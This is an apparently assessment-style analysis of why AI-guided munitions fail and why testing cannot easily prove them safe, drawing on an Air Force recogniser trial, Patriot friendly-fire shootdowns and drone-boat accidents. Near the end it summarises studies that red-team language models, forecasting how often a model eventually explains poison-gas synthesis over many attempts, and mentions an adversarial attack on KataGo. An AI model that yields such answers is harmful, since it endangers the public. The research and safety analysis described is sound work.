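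A US Air Force trial disclosed in December 2021 shows how far performance can fall. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, which Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) summarised, Major General Daniel Simpson described an experimental target-recognition program. The program first received data from a sensor looking at an oblique angle for a single surface-to-surface missile, then from another sensor looking almost straight down for several missiles. On the second set of data, it was right about 25% of the time, while its confidence was about 90%.

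A commander who believed that confidence figure would have expected one identification in ten to be wrong, but about three in four were. A typical recogniser computes a score for each of its categories and converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. If one category fits badly and the others fit even worse, the first can still get 90%. Even if the crew raises the confidence the munition needs before attacking, this may therefore not prevent errors in unfamiliar conditions.

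The trial is weak evidence about how large such drops usually are. Defense One's account does not say how many images were used or how the testers measured accuracy. The testers also changed the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles together, so the result does not show which change caused the drop. Military Times later described the 25% as accuracy in "real conditions", which goes further than Simpson did. Simpson blamed the training data and did not think the Air Force should give up on the technology. But better data is harder for an air force to collect than for a carmaker, because an enemy's missiles are much harder to photograph from every angle than pedestrians are.

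Object recognition systems have improved since 2021, but newer public figures are scarce. Military Times reports that Maven, a Pentagon system that finds objects in imagery, identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. These figures come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. To interpret the drop, assessors would also need the analysts' score in the same conditions, because bad weather makes objects harder for people to identify too.

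No armed force appears to have published results from 2025 or 2026 for a target recogniser in unfamiliar conditions. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons*, expects weapons with AI to share the reliability problems of self-driving cars, including poor handling of uncertainty and faults that stay hidden until particular conditions expose them. Her forecast is plausible but based on another industry. The older trials show that a large drop in performance can happen without anyone intending it, but an assessor cannot use them to work out how large the drop would be for a weapon built today, so the weapon's developer would have to measure it.

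More capable systems may also make errors that are harder to notice. Breaking Defense (2025) reported on an Air Force experiment in which AI planning aids, a different kind of software from target recognisers, made subtle errors such as choosing a sensor that did not suit the weather. A reviewer needs more expertise to catch a mistake like that than to reject an absurd plan.

### Damaged or missing data

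Smoke, mud or a cracked lens can remove part of the data a sensor would normally collect. Suppose a munition checks for people near a tank before it dives. If smoke hides half the picture, the check may find nobody, just as it would if the area were empty. A developer can add a third result, "cannot tell", and make the munition hold its attack in that case. But battlefields are smoky, and users who find that their munitions rarely attack will want to relax the rule.

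A weapon that loses its position data can stray outside its approved area. Suppose the munition's crew has marked out 20 square kilometres, measuring four kilometres from west to east and five from north to south. If jamming blocks the satellite signal, the munition has to estimate its position from its speed and heading, and small errors add up. Once the estimate is wrong by two kilometres to the east or west, half the ground that the munition searches is outside the approved area, and a village could be there. The positions in the munition's log would still all be inside the area, because they are the estimated ones.

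A mistake can also pass from one system to the people using another. Holland Michel gave Popular Science the hypothetical example of a reconnaissance drone that, because of bad data, reports very few civilians in an area. Soldiers who act on the report have no way of knowing it is wrong and may have no time to check. The munition's crew might rely on such a report to decide that the area falls within the operating envelope.

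### Rare targets and false alarms

Even a recogniser that performs as well as it did in testing can be wrong in half of its detections, because targets are rare. Suppose a region contains 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are targets. The recogniser finds 95% of the targets and mistakes 1% of the other vehicles for targets (its false-alarm rate). It therefore flags 95 targets and 99 other vehicles, so 51% of its 194 detections are wrong.

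In general, the share of detections that are correct is

$$P = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

where $s$ is the share of targets that the recogniser finds, $f$ is its false-alarm rate, and $b$ is the base rate, or the share of all vehicles that are targets. In the example $b$ is 1%. In a tank battle in an empty desert, half the vehicles might be targets, and the same recogniser would then be right 99% of the time. A maker could truthfully report either figure, so assessors need to know the base rate where the force intends to use the weapon.

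For 95% of detections over this region to be correct, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.05%. The developer could try requiring two matches before an attack. If the errors on the two looks were independent, the recogniser would still flag about 90 of the targets and only one other vehicle. But if a tractor carrying a long pipe looks like a tank with a gun, it will probably still look like one a second later. The second look then adds very little, so testers have to measure how often errors repeat on the same object.

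### Enemies who hide, decoy and jam

An enemy can deliberately change both the base rate and the recogniser's performance. The table starts from the same 10,000 vehicles and changes one thing at a time. All the numbers are invented.

| Change | Correct detections | Wrong detections | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| Nets reduce the share of targets found from 95% to 40% | 40 | 99 | 29% |
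| The enemy withdraws 90 of the 100 targets | 9.5 | 99 | 9% |
| The enemy adds 400 decoys, of which 90% fool the recogniser | 95 | 459 | 17% |

Soldiers put nets over their tanks to protect themselves, but the munition then finds fewer tanks and just as many tractors, so a larger share of its attacks are on the wrong target. Withdrawing the tanks raises that share even more. An attack on a decoy wastes the munition, and if the decoy is beside a farmhouse, the attack may also kill the people inside.

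Cheap materials can fool an object-recognition system. Popular Science describes an experiment in which researchers put tape on a speed-limit sign to make the 3 in 35 look more like an 8, and a Tesla in self-driving mode accelerated to 85 miles per hour. In another, an object-recognition program mistook an apple for an iPod because of a paper label reading "iPod". Both experiments are several years old and used civilian systems, so the same tricks might not work on a current weapon. An enemy would look for new ones by testing cheap alterations to objects against captured munitions until something worked.

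An enemy can also jam the link to the operator, and so partly control when a supervised weapon becomes unsupervised. Trials with a working link provide little evidence about what happens when the link is jammed.

### Civilians who change their behaviour

Fighting changes how civilians behave, even though they are not trying to fool the munition. A survey in a quiet week might count 50 vehicles an hour on the road through the search area. Once shelling starts and people flee, there might be 1,000 an hour. If the recogniser's false-alarm rate stays at 1%, the expected number of false alarms rises from one every two hours to ten an hour.

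The vehicles also look different. People leave at night without headlights, pile furniture and blankets on their roofs, and drive close together for safety. If they learn that a weapon is targeting vehicles on the road, some will cut across fields or park under trees, just as tank crews do. A developer who tried to reduce false alarms by training the software to treat moving in columns and hiding under trees as signs of an army would make the weapon more likely to attack these people.

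An operation can therefore make the survey meant to support it outdated. Some events that call for a new survey, such as an evacuation order or a bridge closure, are easy to name in advance. Others, such as a rumour that a back road is safe, are hard to detect from outside the area.

### Systems that react to one another

The difficulties so far would affect a single munition. A force that launches many of them creates more. Suppose they respond to heat, so that a burning wreck can trigger another attack, and each strike triggers on average $k$ further strikes. One strike then leads to an expected total of

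$$1 + k + k^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

if $k$ is less than one. With $k$ at 0.2 the total is 1.25 strikes, and with $k$ at 0.8 it is five. If $k$ reaches one, this average has no limit except the number of munitions. Trials with one munition always give a total of one, whatever $k$ is. The value can also rise without any change to the munition, because a commander who sends more of them over the same ground makes it likelier that one is nearby when a wreck starts to burn.

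A force can fly its own weapons together and measure how they interact, but it cannot do this with the enemy's weapons because their software is secret. According to a paper summarised by UNIDIR (2021), interactions between cyber operations and physical weapons pose a related problem because they can make systems more complex and open new vulnerabilities.

Older systems already react to one another. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot air-defence battery mistakenly tracked an American fighter, which bombed the battery's radar in response, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. The fighter's crew believed they were attacking an enemy missile site.

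### How Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft

Patriot batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft in that war, killing three people. Because of official inquiries, these are the best-documented cases of a highly automated weapon choosing the wrong targets in combat. Patriot's software followed programmed rules, so machine learning did not cause the errors. The system was largely automatic, but people launched the missiles, and in the incident that investigators described most fully, the crew decided to fire.

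The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports the British inquiry's findings on how a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado. In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, the aircraft was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. As it began its descent, the battery, which was watching for ballistic missiles, detected it and displayed it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado did not answer. The battery's crew fired in self-defence, killing both airmen.

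The inquiry found several contributory factors, which combined equipment faults with human decisions:

| What happened | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|
| The software classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile | The software applied its criteria, but people had made them broad enough to cover missiles from all over the world instead of those Iraq was known to have |
| The Tornado did not answer the encrypted query | A fault in the aircraft, most likely a power failure that its cockpit did not display |
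| The battery could not use a second, unencrypted query | The battery did not have the codes loaded |
| The Patriot crew lacked a wider picture of the airspace | Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States |
| The crew fired | They followed their rules of engagement and their training, which taught them to react quickly and trust the system |

The inquiry also criticised the Tornado's route and the instructions for flying without a working identification system. It thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. It is unclear how long they could have waited. The Ministry of Defence says they had about a minute to decide, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a US Army Research Laboratory report, says they had less than ten seconds. Whether a person could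 have checked the software's answer depends heavily on which figure is right.

Less is public about the second aircraft, an American F/A-18. According to Hawley, the system misclassified it as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, investigated all three incidents but published only a summary of its classified report. It still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, because the batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened areas they were defending and probably destroyed them all.

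Those nine missiles came amid some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft, which the board describes as a ratio of 4,000 friendly objects to each enemy one. Patriot shot down a friendly aircraft on about one flight in 20,000, so it was right on more than 99.99% of flights. That figure is rough, since many aircraft never came near a battery and others passed several. Yet two of Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. The same base-rate effect makes half of the invented munition's detections wrong. The board noted that largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, which differed greatly from the conditions in Iraq.

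### What earlier tests had already shown

Tests before the war had found the main faults. Hawley reports that Patriot's software misclassified the objects it tracked in a series of operational tests. The developers did not fully correct this in later software, and the information did not reach the crews' training. The Defense Science Board was not surprised that the encrypted identification system performed badly, because the system had also performed badly in many exercises. Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, said in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) that joint tests had found communication problems in telling friend from foe as early as the start of the 1990s.

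The Army also assumed that operators would make up for the software's known errors but, according to Hawley, never tested whether they could. Testing this would have required realistic trials with many friendly aircraft, few missiles and crews who did not know which was which. Testers instead treated the crew's effect on performance as secondary and relied mostly on questionnaires. Later research on why people defer to automated systems supports Hawley's concern, but even a sceptical crew would have struggled with ten seconds to decide and no link to headquarters.

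Hawley wrote as a researcher, and the Army did not adopt his findings as its official position. His account agrees with the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board on the points they all cover, including that training taught crews to trust the system.

Patriot's history is a reason for an autonomy impact assessment to examine what happened after each test as well as the test results. An assessor in 2002 could have predicted this kind of accident fairly well from existing reports. The exact chain of events was much harder to foresee, because it depended on a faulty power supply in one aircraft and a delayed shipment to one Patriot battery.

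### AI-guided drones in Ukraine

Both sides in Ukraine have used enormous numbers of drones, but little of the public evidence concerns weapons that choose their own targets. Some attack drones carry software that keeps following a target after an operator has picked it, so that jamming in the last few seconds does not stop the attack. These drones would not be autonomous weapon systems under this assessment's definition, because a person has selected the target. The software can still switch to a different object by mistake, for example when smoke briefly hides the tank it is following.

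Aero Center and every other Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times said they always leave the final decision to strike to a human operator because of the risk to civilians. These are claims by manufacturers, who would be reluctant to admit otherwise, and no outside body has confirmed them for all the drones in use. The claims also don't establish how much the operator can see, and someone who approves a strike from a blurred picture may catch few of the software's mistakes.

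Videos of successful strikes cannot show how often guided drones attack the wrong thing, because the people who publish them choose which ones to show. To estimate that rate, assessors would need a record of every launch, including the drones that jamming brought down, and confirmation of what each one hit. Even a complete record would come mainly from front-line areas that most civilians have left, so assessors could learn little from it about how the drones would perform in towns.

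Ukraine's drone boats have badly damaged Russia's Black Sea Fleet, but Reuters reported in August 2025 that people mostly steer them by remote control. The US Navy wants boats that move in swarms without human command. Ukraine's success is therefore good evidence that small armed boats can sink ships, but we can learn little from it about whether autonomous ones will work.

### Drone boats off California

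The same Reuters report describes two accidents in American tests that summer, involving drone boats built by the rival companies Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. In July, a drone boat stalled off the coast of California. While officials tried to fix a software problem, the other company's boat hit it, vaulted over its deck and fell back into the water. Some weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat had suddenly accelerated while under tow and capsized the support vessel towing it, throwing the vessel's captain into the water. Rescuers pulled him out, and he declined medical attention.

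The collision is well established, since Reuters obtained videos and checked them against terrain imagery and the markings on one of the boats. Four people told Reuters about the towing accident. The causes are much less certain, because they rest on a press report citing one unnamed person with direct knowledge. That person attributed both accidents to a combination of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and autonomous software from outside suppliers. The Navy and both boat makers declined to comment, and there is no official finding.

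Two people told Reuters that the Pentagon's innovation unit had since paused a contract worth almost $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the autonomous software. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product. The pause does not establish that the software was at fault, because a buyer might stop work to investigate the cause.

If the unnamed source is right, the accidents came from problems in how different companies' products worked together, which tests of each product alone would probably miss. In April, only months before the collision, the Navy's drone-boat office had called a demonstration "a major step forward" for the software that controlled BlackSea's boats. None of this concerns target recognition, and early trials are partly meant to find such faults. But the boats were on open water, which is close to the simplest setting a battlefield offers, and no enemy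 was interfering.

### Are accidents inevitable?

Some researchers argue that accidents like these are a normal product of certain kinds of system. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed this argument in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He called a system complex if its parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned, and tightly coupled if one event follows another too quickly for people to work out what is wrong. In a system with both properties, he argued, small faults will sooner or later combine in a way nobody foresaw, and the damage will spread before anyone can stop it.

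The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of components. Ten components form 45 pairs, and 100 form 4,950, without counting combinations of three or more. Safety devices also add components. The Tornado's identification system was a safety device, and when it failed without a warning, the lack of a signal from it became one of the reasons to fire.

Borrie's *A Limit to Safety* (2014) applies the theory to the systems that keep nuclear weapons on alert, and considers some risks endemic to such technologies. The theory also fits autonomous weapons quite well, which armies often want because they react faster than people. CNAS saw safety and reliability problems to address even when it assumed that autonomous weapons perform their basic functions properly in most conditions. According to UNIDIR's summary of a 2016 paper, teams of humans and machines would be insufficient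 on their own to prevent unintended harm, and the Patriot crew and their system, which shot down the Tornado, were such a team.

The main reply comes from researchers who study organisations that do dangerous work with very few accidents. In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, at the University of California, Berkeley, observed air traffic control, a nuclear power plant and the flight decks of American aircraft carriers. On a carrier, aircraft land within seconds of each other on a crowded, moving deck, so the work is complex and tightly coupled. The researchers attributed the carriers' safety record to habits such as constant training, having several people watch the same thing, and letting even junior sailors stop a landing when they see a problem.

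The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He expected the record to support the optimists but found many near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, a guard in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder and shot at it. This set off sabotage alarms at other bases. At one in Wisconsin, the wrong alarm rang, and pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons, believing war had begun. An officer stopped them before they took off.

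The two sides disagree less than it seems, because accidents can be inevitable and still be rare. An assessor needs to know how often they happen as well as how much harm they do. Airlines have never eliminated fatal accidents, but they now have fewer than one per million flights. A similar rate might well be acceptable for a munition with a small warhead. Perrow's argument is much stronger for nuclear weapons, because even one accident could be too many.

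Aircraft carriers and airlines are safe because they repeat similar operations thousands of times in peacetime and can investigate each near miss. An army could copy some of this by flying the munition unarmed over its own training areas and recording every object it would have attacked. But the army would get far less practice against a real enemy, whose methods may change within weeks.

The force would also have to act on what it learned. After 2003, the Army wrote new Patriot software, partly to prevent a repeat of the shootdowns, and tested it with a unit that had spent months preparing. According to Hawley, friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that caused them were "still all-too-frequent" in that test. The request to release the software nevertheless mostly left out the problems with training and human performance.

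## How much can testing and simulation prove?

Suppose again that a developer flies the munition over 400 tractors and it attacks none of them. The developer wants to claim that it attacks a tractor on fewer than one flight in 10,000. Even if every trial was realistic, 400 flights without an attack support only the claim that the rate is below about one in 134. To support the original claim with trials alone, the developer would need almost 30,000 flights without an attack.

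### How many clean trials are enough?

Let $p$ be the chance that the munition attacks a civilian vehicle on one flight, and assume for now that each flight passes one vehicle. The chance of a flight without a false alarm is $1-p$, and the chance of $n$ such flights in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Testers who want 95% confidence that the rate is below $p$ choose $n$ so that a munition with a rate of $p$ would have at most a 5% chance of a clean record:

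$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly −3 and, for small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$. The last column of the table assumes the developer can manage 20 flights a day.

| Rate that testers want to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at 20 flights a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 15 days |
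| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5 months |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 4 years |

"95% confidence" means that a munition whose rate is right at the limit would pass the test by luck once in 20 attempts. It does not mean that a munition that passes is 95% likely to be good, because that also depends on how many of the munitions tested are bad.

Good munitions often fail such a test. A munition with a true false-alarm rate of 0.05%, half the limit in the second row, would complete 2,995 flights without a false alarm only 22% of the time. Testers can allow for one false alarm, but they then need about 4,740 flights to support the same claim.

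Each of these flights passes only one vehicle, so testers still have to convert the result into a rate for a real flight, as in the earlier example of an area with 300 civilian vehicles.

The 2,995 trials cover only one set of conditions. To claim a rate below 0.1% separately in each of 20 conditions, such as snow, dusk and heavy rain, testers need 59,900 trials. Even then, if they approve the munition separately for each condition, a munition with a rate of exactly 0.1% in all 20 will on average be approved for one of them by luck. To keep the chance of any such mistake to 5%, they would need about 120,000 trials in total.

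### What the formula takes for granted

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble the munition's actual use, and that the munition stays the same throughout. Ordinary test programmes violate all three assumptions.

Suppose the developer owns 30 tractors and flies the munition past each of them 100 times, with no false alarms. Those 3,000 clean trials would be enough to rule out a rate of 0.1% if errors were independent. But if errors repeat on the same vehicle, as they probably would for the earlier tractor with its long pipe, the developer has in effect tested only 30 vehicles, which shows only that fewer than about 9.5% of tractors cause the error. Flying past 3,000 different tractors once each would give much better evidence but be much harder to arrange.

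Trials can also be unintentionally unrepresentative. If a test range cancels flights in fog to avoid losing aircraft, its records will contain no data on flying in fog, but a commander under attack may launch in fog anyway. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, an article by researchers at Georgetown University and the University of Iowa, accepts that testers can try any conventional weapon in only a fraction of its possible settings. It argues that AI makes this problem worse because the weapon's tasks are more complex and its failures are harder to predict, so testers will have to generalise with less confidence and will find it harder to say where a force should not use the weapon.

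The third assumption fails whenever the developer repairs something. If the munition attacks a tractor on flight 2,000 and engineers retrain the recogniser, the earlier flights tested a different munition, and the count should start again. But a developer who restarts often enough can get a clean record by luck. Suppose the true rate is 0.1% and the repairs don't lower it. Each new attempt at 2,995 clean flights has a 5% chance of success, so by the 14th attempt the developer has a better than even chance of a clean record. Assessors therefore need to see the abandoned attempts as well as the successful one. The evidence also becomes less reliable after the munition enters service.

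### When the mix of conditions changes

A test can give an accurate average that is wrong for the next operation. Suppose the munition causes a false alarm on 0.1% of flights over open country and on 5% of flights over villages, where there are more vehicles, walls and shadows. If villages make up 10% of the test flights, the average is

$$0.9 \times 0.1\% + 0.1 \times 5\% = 0.59\%$$

If the force then sends 60% of its flights over villages, the average becomes

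$$0.4 \times 0.1\% + 0.6 \times 5\% = 3.04\%$$

The rate is now five times as high, although the munition, the villages and the open country have not changed. A commander who had seen only the 0.59% figure would have expected about six false alarms in 1,000 flights, but there would have been 30.

Testers can easily fix this problem by recording where each false alarm happens. In 3,000 test flights with the first mix, they would expect about 18 false alarms, 15 of them over villages. They could report the two rates separately, and a planner could then combine them in the proportion the operation required.

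But the planner has to know the proportion, and the testers must have divided the conditions correctly. If parked lorries are the real cause of the false alarms, and the test villages had few of them, the 5% will be wrong for a village with a depot. Small categories also produce weak evidence. If only 300 of a test's 3,000 flights are over villages, even a perfect record there would not rule out an error rate below 1%.

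### More combinations than anyone can test

Conditions also combine. Ten factors such as light and dust, with only four levels each, have $4^{10}$, or 1,048,576, combinations. At 20 flights a day, flying once in each combination would take over 140 years.

Software testers often settle for covering every pair of factors, so that every level of dust, for example, appears at least once with every level of light. Ten factors with four levels each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of levels, which makes 720 combinations to cover. Each flight covers 45 of them, one from each pair. At least 16 flights are therefore needed, and a computer can find a set of about 30 that covers all 720.

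There is some evidence that testing combinations of only a few factors works for ordinary software. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, studied failures in several kinds of program and found that one or two factors were enough to trigger most of them, and that none needed more than six. The same may not hold for a learned recogniser, whose output depends on thousands of pixels at once rather than on a few settings that a programmer chose.

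Pairwise testing will often miss a failure that needs three conditions together, such as low sun, a wet road and a tractor towing a pipe. The ten factors have 7,680 three-way combinations of levels, and 30 flights can cover at most 3,600 of them. Pairwise testing will also usually miss a failure that happens only occasionally. If the munition attacks a tractor on 1% of flights in a particular combination, a single flight in that combination has a 99% chance of missing the failure. Pairwise testing also does not account for factors missing from the list.

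The most important limitation for an assessor is that pairwise testing does not give a failure rate. Testers choose the 30 flights to be as different as possible, so rare conditions appear much more often than they do in use. These flights are a good way to find faults early and cheaply, but assessors should not treat 30 flights without a failure as 30 ordinary trials in the formula above.

### The limits for very safe systems

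Engineers faced the same problem long before learned recognisers existed. Butler and Finelli (1993), two NASA researchers, considered flight-control software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. The usual target for a failure that would destroy an airliner is no more than one per billion hours of flight. By the rule above, showing this with 95% confidence takes about three billion hours of testing without a failure. A thousand copies running day and night would need more than 340 years.

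Butler and Finelli also considered whether engineers could avoid lengthy testing by having separate teams write several versions of the program and letting the versions vote on the output. If two versions each failed once in 10,000 hours, and did so independently, both would fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli objected that engineers cannot assume independence, because different programmers make mistakes on the same difficult cases, and that confirming it by experiment would take as much testing as the method was meant to avoid. The same objection applies to a munition with two recognisers trained on the same pictures.

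In the same year Littlewood and Strigini put the limit another way in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If a system has run for some time without failing, and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for the same time again without failing is only about one half. For separate trials, if we start by treating all failure rates as equally likely, the chance that the next $m$ trials will be clean after $n$ clean ones is

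$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

After 2,995 flights without a false alarm, a force that launches another 2,995 munitions has about a 50% chance of at least one. If it launches 20,000, the chance rises to 87%.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how much test driving it would take to show that self-driving cars are safe. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars had a death rate no higher than this would take 275 million miles without a death, or about 12.5 years of continuous driving by 100 cars. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. The report concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale and that developers needed additional methods.

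These limits are less severe for some weapons than for airliners. An army with cheap, reusable munitions and a few years for testing could demonstrate an error rate of one in 1,000, or even one in 10,000. It probably couldn't do this for a large missile that costs a million dollars and is destroyed on every realistic flight. Testers can therefore prove the least about the weapons that do the most damage per error.

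Counting related but more common events may get round part of the problem. In Kalra and Paddock's figures, injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the corresponding demonstration for injuries takes only 3.9 million miles. Testers of the munition could similarly count the flights on which it began to track a tractor but then broke off. These near misses are evidence about attacks that testers have not yet seen, provided the same causes lie behind both.

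### Starting from earlier evidence

The formula leaves out what people usually know about the munition before the trials. Engineers may have tested the recogniser on stored pictures, or the force may have used an earlier model for years. Bayesian methods express such knowledge as a probability for each possible failure rate, then update these probabilities as trial results come in.

Suppose the munition is either sound, with a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, or flawed, with a rate of 1%. An engineer who has studied it puts the chance that it is flawed at 10%, and an outside critic puts it at 50%. They watch 300 flights without a false alarm. A sound munition would produce this record 97% of the time and a flawed one 5% of the time. The engineer should now put the chance of a flaw at 0.6% and the critic at 4.8%, so both have good reason to be reassured.

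If "flawed" means a rate of 0.1%, the same 300 flights barely change either person's estimate. The engineer's probability that the munition is flawed falls from 10% to 8%, and the critic's from 50% to 43%. A munition with a rate of 0.1% would usually get through 300 flights without trouble, so a clean record is only weak evidence that a munition is sound. A report that gives only the engineer's 8% doesn't show readers that this figure mostly reflects the engineer's initial opinion.

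Bayesian methods can therefore save many trials if the earlier evidence comes from nearly the same munition in similar conditions and other people can check it. Assessors must also avoid counting a result twice, once in the starting probability and again among the trials. They should repeat the calculation with a sceptic's starting probability and gather more evidence if the verdict changes. Otherwise, the choice of starting probability matters little. Littlewood and Strigini were pessimistic about extreme targets even with Bayesian methods, because a short test can leave someone almost certain that a system fails only once in a billion hours only if they were almost certain before it began.

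### Testing the hard cases on purpose

Random flights are an inefficient way to learn about rare conditions. If smoke covers a village on one flight in 1,000, testers would need about 299,000 random flights to encounter it 299 times. They could instead create smoke and fly through it 299 times. If they see no false alarms, they can be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate in smoke is below 1%, in which case smoke adds at most 0.001 percentage points to the overall rate.

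The conversion assumes that smoke occurs on one flight in 1,000. If heavy shelling puts smoke over the village on one flight in five, the same clean record rules out only a contribution above 0.2% to the overall failure rate. Testers need to know how common the hard conditions are in use, or at least to publish the result for smoke separately so that others can do the calculation. They must also test enough easy flights, in case the system fails in conditions they thought were safe.

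A more aggressive stress test uses a search program that alters the scene until the munition makes an error. Training an attacker worked very well against the Go program KataGo, exposing a flaw that its users had apparently missed for years. But Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that such searches may find failures so rare that no one would ever meet them, and may miss common ones by searching in the wrong place or getting stuck on a mediocre answer.

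A search for failures can prove that a failure is possible by finding one, but if it finds none, the strength of that evidence depends on how thorough the search was. A testing team can measure thoroughness by planting a known fault in a copy of the recogniser and seeing whether the search finds it.

### What simulated flights are worth

A simulator can run a million flights of the munition over a weekend. That removes almost all the uncertainty that comes from a small number of trials, but not the uncertainty about whether the simulator is accurate. If it models dust as thinner than it really is, all million flights will share that error. Zero false alarms in those flights would then support a false alarm rate below 0.0003% in the simulator, but might be no evidence of the rate on a real dusty road.

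*Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* recommends using data from actual conditions when the risks of using a weapon are especially high, partly because commanders and operators will trust it more. The paper also notes that developers train many military algorithms in simulated environments that rely on machine learning. If testers then use the same environment, the recogniser may have learned its peculiarities, such as shadows that are always slightly too sharp, and will do better there than outdoors.

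Field trials can show whether a simulator is accurate, but rare failures are nearly useless for this check because the trials contain too few of them. If a simulator predicts false alarms on 0.1% of flights and testers make 50 real flights without one, the result is consistent with the prediction, but it would also be consistent with a rate of 5%.

A better check is to compare what happens on every flight. Testers can reproduce each of the 50 real flights in the simulator, with the same vehicles, height and weather, and compare the recogniser's score for each vehicle and the distance at which it first detects the vehicle. If the simulated munition scores a tractor at 0.2 where the real one scores it at 0.6, testers can tell that something is wrong with the simulator without waiting for an attack. They should record the simulator's predictions before flying, or they will be tempted to adjust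 the simulator until it matches the results.

A simulator that passes checks against field trials is credible under the conditions of those trials and slightly beyond them. It may interpolate well between light and heavy dust if testers have checked both, but its results for snow deserve little trust if there have been no test flights in snow.

Simulation is more convincing when it reveals a fault than when it estimates a failure rate. If a simulated munition attacks a red tractor at dusk, testers can check this with a real red tractor at dusk in a few flights. They have no similarly quick way to confirm a simulated failure rate of one in a million. This is a good reason to use most simulated flights to find faults and to make only modest claims about failure rates.

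The article also supports fielding a weapon gradually. It quotes an earlier report on testing that compares this to training junior doctors, who get riskier unsupervised tasks as they prove themselves. The munition's crew might at first approve every strike while the munition records what it would have attacked alone. These flights would be far more representative than tests on any range. They would still provide little evidence about situations where nobody is available to approve a strike, since forces may use the munition differently once it no longer needs supervision.

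### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

In the trials so far, a tractor that the munition nearly attacked counts the same as one it ignored. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI company Anthropic, found a way to use near misses in tests of language models. A developer may test a model on 1,000 requests and then release it to people who send billions. The researchers wanted to predict from the small test whether the model would do something dangerous at the larger scale, such as explaining how to make a poison gas.

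A language model's answers vary, so a request that it refuses today may succeed on the 500th attempt. The researchers estimated this chance for each request, either by asking many times or by reading the probability of a particular answer from the model. They then looked at the requests with the highest chances. As the number of requests $n$ grows, the chance for the worst one, $Q(n)$, tends to rise along a regular curve:

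$$-\log Q(n) = c\,n^{-k}$$

Here $c$ and $k$ are constants that the researchers fitted to the ten riskiest requests in the small test. The curve is based on extreme value theory. Hydrologists use related methods to estimate the worst flood in 1,000 years from a much shorter record.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the worst request in 100 succeeds 1% of the time and the worst in 1,000 succeeds 10% of the time. The chance has risen from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$, so the exponent has halved. If the curve holds, the exponent will halve again with each further tenfold increase in the number of requests. The worst request in 10,000 should then succeed about 32% of the time and the worst in 100,000 about 56% of the time, even though the developer never saw a request that succeeded more than half the time.

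The researchers compared such forecasts with results from larger sets of requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the risk across 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Over a wider range of settings, 72% of the forecasts for the worst request were that accurate. Underestimates, the more dangerous error, made up 34% of the forecasts, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

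A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten is good for an event that nobody has observed, but a tenfold error is the difference between a munition making one false alarm in 10,000 flights and one in 1,000. An assessor could use such a forecast to conclude that a weapon needs more work, but it would be weak grounds for approving a weapon that only just met its limit.

Testers could perhaps adapt the method to the munition. A typical recogniser gives the same answer for the same picture, so they would have to vary the picture. They could take 1,000 recorded tractors, show each one from hundreds of slightly different angles and in different light, and count how often the munition would attack it. A tractor that the munition left alone on its only real flight might be attacked from 2% of angles. The testers should rely on these counts and not on the recogniser's confidence scores, which were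 far too high in the Air Force trial. No one appears to have published such a forecast for a weapon.

Jones and colleagues say their forecasts require the small test and the later use to draw on the same kinds of request. They checked the method only up to a thousandfold increase, and did not test what happens when users change or attackers adapt to the model. For the munition, the forecast might work for a larger number of similar tractors on similar farms. It would fail if farmers began to cover their tractors with camouflage nets, because the earlier pictures showed no sign of that trend.

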